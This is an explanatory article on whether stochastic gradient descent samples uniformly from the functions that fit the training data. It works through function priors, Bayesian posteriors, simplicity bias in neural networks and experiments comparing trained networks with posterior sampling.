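# Does stochastic gradient descent sample uniformly from the functions that fit the training data?

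## What it means to sample uniformly from the functions that fit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of simple units and returns an output, such as the label "dog". Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant (also counted as a weight) and applies a fixed nonlinear rule. A common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units, called the architecture, and training sets the weights.

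A network is trained on a set of inputs with known correct outputs, called the training set. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, it picks a random batch of training examples, measures the network's error on them (the loss), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Engineers often use a close variant such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

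A network is trained to give good answers on inputs outside the training set. To estimate how well it does, researchers count its errors on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) defines the generalisation error of a function h in the usual way, as L(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)], its average loss over fresh examples (x, y) from the source. A network generalises well when this number is low. But many functions can agree on every training example and differ everywhere else, so fitting the training set does not determine L(h). Researchers disagree about what selects one function from those that fit.

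### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that standard image networks can fit random labels. They randomly relabelled the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained the networks without changing the SGD settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 9.78% on the test images, which is chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it scored 85.75% on the test images without regularisation (extra measures that discourage complicated solutions) and about 89% with random cropping of the images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception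 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network can memorise any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each with only 2n + d weights. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto different points on a line. It then places n thresholds along the line, one just before each input, and attaches to each threshold a ReLU unit that stays at zero until an input lies beyond it. The first input on the line activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the required output. The second input activates the first two units, and the second unit's output weight makes up the difference. Each later unit corrects the output for its own input in the same way. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, as in the experiments, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number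 in the small Inception network.

Networks trained on random labels should perform at chance, since such labels carry no information about the test images. The 85.75% is surprising because the network could have fitted the true training labels and still given nonsense answers on other images. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted varying fractions of the labels, the networks fitted every mixture perfectly. Suppose a network has fitted 40,000 true labels and 10,000 random ones. If we treat the 10,000 images as a test set, the network is a function that fits its training set and does no better than chance on the test. SGD can therefore reach such functions, but when given only the 40,000 true labels, it finds a function that does much better on the test.

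*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the paper, uses "effective capacity" for the set of functions that a training procedure can reach, as opposed to all those the architecture could represent. The random-label runs put a high lower bound on the size of that set.

### Three distributions over functions

Weights and functions are different things, and much of the later dispute depends on keeping them apart. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the link between them a name. If Θ is the set of possible weight settings and F the set of functions the network can express, the parameter-function map is

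M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ,

the rule that takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. Exchange two units in a layer, together with all their connections, and the outputs stay exactly as they were. Set a unit's outgoing weights to zero, and its incoming weights can take any value at all without effect. Some functions allow far more of this slack than others.

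Draw weights at random from some distribution p(θ), usually the one that engineers use to start training. The function prior is the probability that the untrained network computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where 1[...] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. If the weights take only finitely many values, the integral is a sum, and with equally likely settings P(f) is just the fraction of settings that compute f.

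Now bring in a training set S and discard every function that gets any example wrong. Rescaling the remainder so that it sums to one gives the posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. One could sample from this distribution without any gradient descent, by drawing random weights over and over until some draw happened to fit. Among fitting functions, all the differences in P_B come from P(f), because P(S) is the same for every one of them.

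What SGD does is a separate matter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the probability that training ends at f as

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[f_θ' = f] P_SGD(θ'|θ, S) p(θ) dθ dθ',

where θ is the random start, θ' the setting at which training stops, and P_SGD(θ'|θ, S) the chance of getting from one to the other. Their training stops after the first pass through the data that leaves no training errors, and they discard runs that never get there. Intuitively P_SGD(f|S) measures how large a share of the starting points drains into f.

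We can state the rival hypotheses using these three quantities. *Uniform over functions* means that P_SGD(f|S) = 1/N for every fitting function, where N is the number of representable functions that fit S. *Uniform over weights* means that P_SGD(f|S) = P_B(f|S), with p(θ) flat or nearly so. Each fitting weight setting then has the same chance, so a function's chance is proportional to its share of weight space. *Optimiser bias* means that P_SGD departs from P_B systematically, by a large or small amount, because the training steps make some fitting functions more likely than their share of weight space would. This bias is in addition to the architectural bias, which is any preference for some functions already present in randomly drawn weights.

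Valle Pérez and colleagues state as an informal assumption that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". They mean uniformly over a region of weight space, not over functions. The point of their paper is that sampling this region evenly produces extremely uneven sampling of functions. P(f) alone doesn't establish anything about trained networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states that P(f) is informative about SGD only to the extent that SGD approximates Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior, meaning that P_SGD is close to P_B.

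A related claim, the volume hypothesis, concerns weight space. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define it as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those with low generalisation error occupy a large volume. They note that other recent papers use the phrase for the volume of regions with low training error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the intended consequence that any procedure that lowers the training loss is likely to find a good solution, and that random guessing should generalise about as well as gradient descent. The hypothesis is weaker in one respect than uniformity over weights, since SGD could sample the fitting region unevenly and still find mostly good solutions. It also depends on more than the network and the training set because, as Pakman and colleagues point out, generalising well depends on the right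 answers for unseen inputs.

### A threshold unit with 27 settings

A single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work through completely. Its weights w1 and w2 and its added constant b can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings. The unit outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. A function here is a list of four outputs, one for each possible input, and the 27 settings produce 13 different functions.

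| Outputs on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Number of settings | Settings (w1, w2, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | b = −1 except (1, 1, −1); b = 0 with neither w1 nor w2 positive |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | b = 1 with neither w1 nor w2 negative |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 1, −1) |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | (1, −1, 0) |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
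| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | (0, −1, 1) |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | (1, −1, 1) |

There are sixteen possible lists of four binary outputs, and three of them are missing. No single threshold unit can produce "exactly one input is 1" or its reverse. The third, "not both", is missing only because it needs b = 2 when w1 and w2 are both −1.

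Before training, P(constant 0) is 12/27, or 44%, while most functions have probability 1/27. Suppose the training set has two examples, (0,0) and (1,0), both with correct output 0. Four functions fit, the ones whose output lists begin 0, 0. Fifteen of the 27 settings compute one of these functions, so P(S) = 15/27, and 12 of those 15 compute the constant 0.

The optimiser here is the perceptron rule, a simple form of SGD with one example per batch and steps of size one. Whenever the unit wrongly outputs 1, the rule subtracts the input from the weights and subtracts 1 from b. It checks (0,0) and then (1,0), and repeats until both are right. Suppose the weights and b start at (1, 1, 1). On (0,0) the sum is 1, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 and b drops to 0. On (1,0) the sum is again 1, so w1 drops to 0 and b to −1. The setting is now (0, 1, −1), which gets both examples right and computes the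 constant function 0. Repeating this from all 27 starts gives the last column below.

| Function that fits | Outputs on the unseen (0,1), (1,1) | Uniform over functions | Uniform over weights | Perceptron rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0, 0 | 25% | 12/15 = 80% | 22/27 = 81.5% |
| 1 only on (0,1) | 1, 0 | 25% | 1/15 = 6.7% | 2/27 = 7.4% |
| Copy of x2 | 1, 1 | 25% | 1/15 = 6.7% | 2/27 = 7.4% |
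| 1 only on (1,1) | 0, 1 | 25% | 1/15 = 6.7% | 1/27 = 3.7% |

The perceptron column is much closer to the weight count than to the function count, though it matches neither. Fifteen of the starts already fit and never move. Of the other twelve, ten end at the constant 0 and none ends at the function that is 1 only on (1,1). That function needs w1 = 1 with b = −1, and the update that lowers b to −1 also lowers w1. This is a simple case of optimiser bias, because the function has as much weight space as each of two other functions that fit, but no sequence of updates reaches it.

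Such a preference can depend on small details of training. If the rule checks (1,0) before (0,0), the 27 runs end at the constant 0 in 21 cases, at "1 only on (0,1)" in 3, at the copy of x2 in 2, and at "1 only on (1,1)" in 1. The share of the constant 0 falls to 77.8%, now slightly below its share of fitting weights. The training data matter too. If a third example is added, with output 1 on (0,1), only two functions fit, each produced by one weight setting, so sampling uniformly over functions gives the same predictions as sampling uniformly over weights.

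Whether a preference for the constant 0 reduces error depends on the correct function. If the correct function is the constant 0, sampling uniformly over fitting weights gives an expected error of 2/15, or about 13%, on the two unseen inputs. If it is the copy of x2, the expected error is about 87%. Sampling uniformly over functions gives an expected error of 50% in both cases. This unit with three weights shows only that the three distributions can differ, and is not evidence about networks with millions of weights.

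### Why evenness over functions fails in practice

The toy case gives 50% because the four functions that fit cover all four ways of labelling the two unseen inputs, so choosing uniformly among them is the same as tossing a fair coin for each input. Sampling uniformly from the functions that fit has the same effect whenever a network can produce every labelling of the unseen inputs while fitting the training set, no matter how large the training set is or how regular its pattern.

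For 100 unseen inputs with binary labels there are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, labellings. An even draw gets 50 wrong on average. The number of labellings with at most three errors is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751,

so the chance of three errors or fewer is 166,751 / 2^100, about 1.3 in 10^25. Mingard and colleagues give the same order of magnitude for their own setting, which had 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, with odd and even as the two labels, and 100 test images. The networks that they trained with SGD got fewer than two of the 100 wrong on average. With ten classes, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an even draw would give 10% test accuracy in place of 85.75%.

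Mingard and colleagues found that their digit network could express functions with the full range of test errors. This counts against the reply, which a defender of uniformity might make, that the network cannot represent all those labellings and the uniform draw is over a smaller, better-behaved set. And if the set were small enough for a uniform draw to be 98% right, that accuracy would come entirely from the restriction to that set, not from drawing uniformly.

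Statisticians have a general result behind this. According to the "no free lunch" theorem as Gerbelot and colleagues present it, for every learning rule there is some source of data on which the expected error is at least

1/2 − m / (2|X|),

even though a perfect function exists, where m is the number of training examples and |X| the number of possible inputs. The small improvement on a half comes from having memorised the training examples. An ordinary learning rule does this badly on some sources and much better on others. An even draw over functions, where every labelling is available, does about this badly on all of them. In the threshold example m is 2 and |X| is 4, the bound is 1/4, and the even draw meets it exactly, with no errors on the two inputs seen and one expected error on the two unseen. Learning from examples requires some preference among the functions that fit, which the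 field calls an inductive bias. Pakman and colleagues state the position as of 2026 in these terms: networks of the usual kind do not behave as if they picked a hypothesis uniformly at random from an enormous class, and the distribution they induce leans sharply towards simple functions.

Trained networks look more like uniform samplers when they memorise random labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10 with true labels and 20 more on a single fixed set of random labels. The networks with true labels largely agreed with one another on test images. Those with random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but diverged on the test images, each growing more confident as they diverged. The paper also mentions additional experiments, without showing them, in which the predicted label for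 a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes as the random start varied. Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise, which seems too strong. The labels for each image could be spread evenly even if there were strong regularities across images. For example, two near-identical photographs might always get the same label as each other. Uniformity over functions would rule out such regularities. Twenty networks are also far too few to tell one distribution over whole labellings from another.

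### What "uniform" depends on

So far every count has been over a finite set, where "equally likely" has a clear meaning. But weights in theory are real numbers, and most functions of interest take real inputs. On an unbounded range no uniform distribution exists, because any constant density adds up to infinity. On a bounded range one exists, but it depends on the coordinate. For example, if the lines y = ax have a slope a drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of a slope below one half is 1/2. If the same lines are described by s = a² and s is uniform instead, the chance is 1/4. Neither description is more natural than the other, and the space of all continuous functions has no counterpart to ordinary volume. Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank. Some arguments about the goals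 of AI systems use this principle.

Sampling uniformly over weights instead of functions leaves this dependence in place. If b in the threshold example ranges over {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2} and w1 and w2 keep their ranges, the same four functions fit the two training examples, so sampling uniformly over functions still gives each one 25%. But all nine settings with b = −2 compute the constant 0, which raises its share of the fitting weights from 12 of 15 (80%) to 21 of 24 (87.5%). Adding a switch g, equal to 0 or 1, that multiplies w2 has a similar effect. With the original range of b, the unit can still compute exactly the same functions, but the constant 0 now has 27 of the 30 fitting settings (90%), because w2 is irrelevant when g is 0. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) traces the uneven distribution over functions to this kind of redundancy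 in the weights.

Researchers choose the distribution over weights in different ways. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues put "uniform" in quotation marks and use the usual starting distributions for training, either Gaussian or uniform within a box. Elsewhere in the paper they restrict each weight to a finite list of values, as in the threshold example, which makes the distribution exactly uniform. Pakman and colleagues allow only the values −1 and +1. Valle Pérez and colleagues observe that the region of zero training error may be unbounded, so they use a Gaussian with a large variance, which in high dimensions closely resembles a uniform distribution over a sphere. In the empirical literature, "uniform over weights" therefore usually means that weights are drawn from a standard starting distribution and kept if they fit the training data.

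The effect of the weight distribution depends on the architecture. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian and box-shaped distributions of several widths on a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs, and the overall curve of function probabilities hardly changed. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a ten-layer network, also with seven binary inputs, whose units use tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out for large sums. Its preference for simple functions in P(f) weakened as the spread of the weights grew, and the networks with the weaker preference generalised markedly worse on simple targets. The two results probably differ because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without added constants by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of its output, while larger weights push tanh units into their flat parts, where they act almost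 like switches. A claim that SGD samples uniformly over weights therefore needs to specify the distribution of the weights.

For functions, the practical remedy is to look at only finitely many inputs. Mingard and colleagues identify a function with the labels that a network gives to a fixed test set, typically of 100 items with two possible labels. Each fitting function is then a string of 100 zeros and ones, and two networks with the same string count as the same function, whatever they do on other inputs. This description is coarse, and the probabilities depend on which test items the researcher picks. But it lets researchers estimate both P_B and P_SGD by counting repeats, at least for the most probable strings. The test set has to stay small because each added item doubles the number of possible strings, and before long no string turns up twice in a million training runs. For a task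 of classifying film reviews, Mingard and colleagues cut the test set to 50 items and used 45,000 reviews for training, so that the same function would come up often enough to count.

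## Counting the functions that random and trained networks compute

A computer can list every setting of a threshold unit somewhat larger than the one with 27 settings. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) went through every setting of a unit with seven binary inputs. Each weight and the added constant could take eight values, evenly spaced from −3.5 to 3.5, giving 8^8 (about 16.8 million) settings. If the unit outputs 1 only when its sum is positive, 717,517 of these settings, or about one in 23, compute the constant function 0. Networks with several layers and continuous weights have too many settings to list, so researchers draw weights at random and count how often each function turns up.

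### Random networks with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions for a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They checked that the network can express almost all of them. Then they sampled up to 10^10 random weight settings, recorded the function each one computed, and ranked the functions by frequency.

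If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10^10 draws would be about 1.5 in 10^19. In fact, some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r),

where r is a function's rank. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in ordinary text, and here it has no constants to adjust. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, the second half of that, and the third a third of it. Extended to the last rank, the law gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation. By the same law, a function beyond rank 110 million or so appears less than once on average in 10^10 draws, and all the functions ranked higher hold only about a fifth of the total probability.

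The functions at the top of the ranking are simple. The theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the function's output string. A very short program can print 128 zeros, while a string without any pattern needs a program about as long as the string. No algorithm can compute K(f) exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation, K̃(f), based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and counts new patterns. All the high-probability functions had low K̃(f). The probabilities also correlated with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

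Their explanation is a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability.

The bound assumes that a short program can compute the whole parameter-function map, and therefore the probability of every function. A standard coding method then gives each function a code word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, so more probable functions get shorter code words. A function with probability 1/1,000, for example, gets a code word of about ten bits. The program and the code word together describe f completely, so K(f) can exceed log2(1/P(f)) by at most roughly the length of the program. Rearranging this gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), where c is a constant, which means that a function with high probability must be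 simple.

The bound requires the map to be simple compared with the functions it produces. Neural networks meet this condition because a few lines specify the number of layers and units and the activation rule, however many weights there are. Many settings must also lead to the same function, since otherwise the probabilities could not vary. The compression measure must track the true complexity reasonably well. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers can fit a and b with little sampling and often predict them with none. Other systems that follow the pattern include RNA and protein shapes and models of financial markets, according to the same paper.

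But the bound is only an upper limit on probability, so it would still hold if every function were equally likely, as Mingard and colleagues point out. Each of the 2^128 functions would then have probability 2^−128, which satisfies the bound because no function has a complexity much above 128 bits. The theory implies that if a network is much more likely to compute some functions than others, the likelier ones are simple. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network has such a strong bias.

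Valle Pérez and colleagues also studied a more realistic case, a four-layer convolutional network (a design for images that applies the same small filter across the whole picture) labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images with a nearby input that the network labels differently. The probability of a labelling correlated well with this ratio too.

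### Architectures without a preference for simplicity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked whether all neural networks favour simple functions. They took networks with two inputs between −1 and 1, drew the weights from uniform distributions, and computed the output on a regular grid of inputs, which gives a greyscale picture of the function. They measured the picture's complexity in three ways, and the three correlated closely. The first is the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture,

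C = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k. Smooth shading gets a low score and fine static a high one. The second measure replaces the waves with polynomials of increasing order, and the third is Lempel-Ziv compression.

With ReLU units, virtually every random network computed a function of low complexity, at every depth and weight size tested. These networks can represent complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that random draws almost never produce. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. The number of units per layer made no difference.

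Other components of modern networks also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying units' values together, as the attention layers in language models do, raised complexity. Even so, transformers, the architecture of most language models, produced simple sequences when their weights were random, and changes to the architecture could alter this tendency.

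Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. They add that the common architectures are a selected group, because engineers have spent years keeping the ones that work. They argue that an architecture biased towards more complex functions is better for some tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. It has one layer of sine units, each fixed at its own frequency, so random output weights make all frequencies equally strong, and the resulting functions look like white noise. Its untrained distribution is much closer to uniform over functions than that of a ReLU network. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias toward any level of complexity. Training did not add such a bias.

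### How strong the preference has to be

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) gives an idea of how much architectural bias is needed. Its tanh networks, which generalised worse when their initial weights had a larger spread, had seven binary inputs and 40 units per layer, like the ReLU network above. Each network trained until it fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs and was then tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked evenly among them did no better than chance on the test. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, training most often produced a function simpler than the one that generated the labels. At a standard deviation of 8, it typically produced a more complex one.

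The paper estimates that at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this preference was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. The paper reports a nearly flat distribution over complexity at a standard deviation of 1.

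Suppose instead that the probability of each function falls only as 2^(−K/2). A single 20-bit function is then 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as a single 100-bit function. But there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so as a group they are about a trillion times as likely as the 20-bit functions. A random network would therefore almost always compute a complex function, even though each simple function is far more likely than any single complex one.

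A flat distribution over complexity leaves the training data to do much of the selecting. In the preprint version of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, predicted the complexity of trained networks with

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions with that complexity. The second factor is roughly the chance that such a function fits all the training examples. A function that is wrong on a quarter of all inputs has a chance of about one in 100 million of fitting 64 random examples. The prediction contains nothing about SGD, yet it captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs with an SGD variant, for several targets and training set sizes and for both spreads of the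 weights. It was a test of complexity levels, however, and two procedures could favour the same level of complexity while returning different functions.

They also trained tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A larger spread of weights and more layers both increased the test error, as they had in the small network.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they change the architectural bias and measure the effect on generalisation. They show that a strong preference in P(f) goes with good generalisation, and that SGD doesn't make up for a weak one in these networks. But they don't fully separate architectural bias from optimiser bias, because the spread of the random weights also determines where SGD starts. A network that starts with large weights may train differently as well as having a different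 function prior.

### A million training runs on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues compared the optimiser distribution P_SGD(f|S) with the posterior P_B(f|S) function by function. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to classify MNIST handwritten digits as odd or even, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images.

To estimate P_SGD, they drew random starting weights and ran SGD with batches of 32 images, using the squared difference between the output and the correct value (−1 or +1) as the loss. Once a network fitted the training set, they recorded the labels it gave the 100 test images, which identify the function, and started again with new weights. A function's frequency over a million runs estimates its probability.

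Estimating P_B by drawing random weights isn't possible here, because practically no draw would fit all 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues instead used an approximation that becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide. Each output of a wide network with random weights is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the outputs for any set of images then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. The architecture determines the covariance between the outputs for each pair of images, which measures how strongly they vary together.

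Once these covariances are known, there are exact formulas for the effect of the training labels. Given the training set, the outputs on the test images are again Gaussian, with

mean = K_ES (K_SS + s²I)^−1 y,

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + s²I)^−1 K_SE.

Here y lists the training labels as −1 or +1, K_SS contains the covariances among the training images, K_EE those among the test images, K_ES and K_SE those between the two sets, and I is the identity matrix. The variance allowed around the training labels, s², is set at 0.002. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of 100 outputs from this distribution and used the sign of each output as its label.

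The two distributions were very similar. Networks trained with SGD got 1.88% of the test labels wrong on average, and draws from the posterior got 1.61% wrong. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30 that fit the training data, made up 90% of the probability in each distribution. For most of the common functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten.

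The repeated functions are further evidence that SGD does not sample uniformly from the functions that fit the training data. If it did, the chance of any repeat among a million runs would have been about 4 in 10^19.

The agreement on 913 functions provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks' errors on different test images were almost independent, so they could predict the probability of a whole string of labels by multiplying the probabilities for the single images. They also found that a few hard images accounted for most of the errors. If SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on those images, their probabilities for hundreds of functions will also be similar. Mingard and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for the agreement. The experiment is close to a comparison of 100 error rates, only a few of which are large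 enough to matter.

### Other data, other optimisers and another model of wide networks

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on other tasks. The table covers the tasks where they used the squared loss and could sample the posterior directly. "Shared functions" are those found both by training and by sampling from the posterior.

| Task and training method | Error, trained | Error, posterior | Trained networks' probability in shared functions | Posterior's probability in shared functions |
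|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Clothing images, convolutional network, SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits with 20% random training labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Some rows are more informative than others. For the clothing images, both methods returned the same single function more than 99% of the time, so there were hardly any other probabilities to compare. The film reviews had only 2,200 training runs, so the small sample may explain some of the missing overlap.

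SGD and the posterior differ substantially in the last row, where Mingard and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training labels with random ones and used 50 test images. SGD still found almost all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its probability was in functions that never appeared in the draws from the posterior. Its error was also more than twice the posterior's. With correct labels and the same number of test images, SGD's error was slightly lower than the posterior's, at 2.64% against 3.22%.

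The overlap also shrank with fewer training examples. With 1,000 digits and Adagrad, another variant of SGD, functions found in the posterior made up only about 40% of the trained networks' probability. The agreement was much closer with 5,000 or 10,000 digits. The two distributions therefore agree least when many functions remain plausible after training data are taken into account, which is when the method of selection matters most.

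Mingard and colleagues explain this with a heuristic argument about volume. They compare the volume of weight space that computes a function with the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If the volumes for different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins will probably rank in the same order regardless of the details of training, but those details can decide the outcome when the volumes are similar. Random labels make the posterior less uneven, so by this argument the agreement should be weaker, as they found.

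Most of the other comparisons used the cross-entropy loss, which is more common for classification and penalises a network for giving low probability to the correct label. The posterior has no exact formula under this loss, so Mingard and colleagues needed a second approximation, called expectation propagation. The correlation remained strong for Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, all variants of SGD. Expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities, so the researchers rescaled its estimates to sum to one, by a factor of 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals and 115,000 for the film reviews. For the film reviews, this comparison can therefore show whether the two methods rank functions similarly, but not whether the probabilities match.

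Mingard and colleagues also compared both distributions with the neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error on the digits was 1.69%, compared with 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. But ten million samples from it included none of the functions that made up 34.2% of SGD's probability and 22.5% of the posterior's, so procedures with almost the same average error can differ substantially in the functions they return. One reason for the gap is that the model was strongly biased towards a single function with two errors. Mingard and colleagues describe the result as surprising and suggest that the infinitely small steps may be responsible. Theorems about wide networks, discussed later, also distinguish training by gradient descent from sampling the posterior.

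### What the agreement implies about SGD

Mingard and colleagues conclude that these networks generalise mainly because of the parameter-function map, and that SGD is not the primary source of their inductive bias. The error rates support this for the digits, since the posterior, which involves no gradient descent, already achieves nearly all the improvement over chance. But the inference depends on several steps that the experiment only partly tests.

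The posterior describes an infinitely wide network, while the trained network had 1,024 units per layer. The formulas above also require outputs close to −1 or +1 on the training images, but SGD stopped as soon as every output had the correct sign. Mingard and colleagues expect these differences to have little effect. They checked this on the seven-input network, where direct random draws at finite width are possible, and found probabilities of similar size for SGD and the posterior. With the cross-entropy loss, SGD roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. They also cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences from SGD.

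A million runs can measure a function's probability only if it is well above one in a million. The paper acknowledges that it can only conjecture how SGD treats the vast number of less likely functions. SGD and the posterior already show signs of differing near the limit of what could be measured. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the million posterior draws, while only about 400 of the posterior draws gave functions that SGD never found. If the two distributions were the same, these numbers would be similar. SGD therefore spreads more of its probability over functions that are rare in the posterior.

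Describing a function by its labels on 100 images also hides how networks differ on other images. Suppose two groups of networks agree on all 100 images but disagree on many others, and the posterior gives the groups equal probability. If SGD always returned a network from the first group, the experiment would still show SGD matching the posterior perfectly.

Agreement within a factor of ten is very close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it still allows differences that matter in practice. Suppose the posterior gives 90% to a function with one error and 10% to a function with five errors, for an average of 1.4 errors. If an optimiser gave them 30% and 70%, neither probability would change by more than a factor of seven, but the average would rise to 3.8 errors.

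Even an exact match would not explain why the distributions agree. SGD may favour simple functions because they take up more weight space, or because the training steps introduce a similar bias. The tanh experiments support the first explanation, since the results of training changed along with the function prior, although SGD's starting point changed too. The Fourier network of Teney and colleagues, a separate research group, also supports it. By contrast, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) shares three of its four authors with the digit experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

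Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do better. The posterior is their answer to the first, and they expect the choice of optimiser and its settings to matter for the second. In their experiments with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the error on the digits was 2.63% with Adagrad, 2.20% with Adam, 1.23% with Adadelta and 1.02% with RMSprop. The architecture and training data, and therefore the posterior, were the same in all four cases, so the posterior cannot explain why the error was more than twice as high with Adagrad as with RMSprop.

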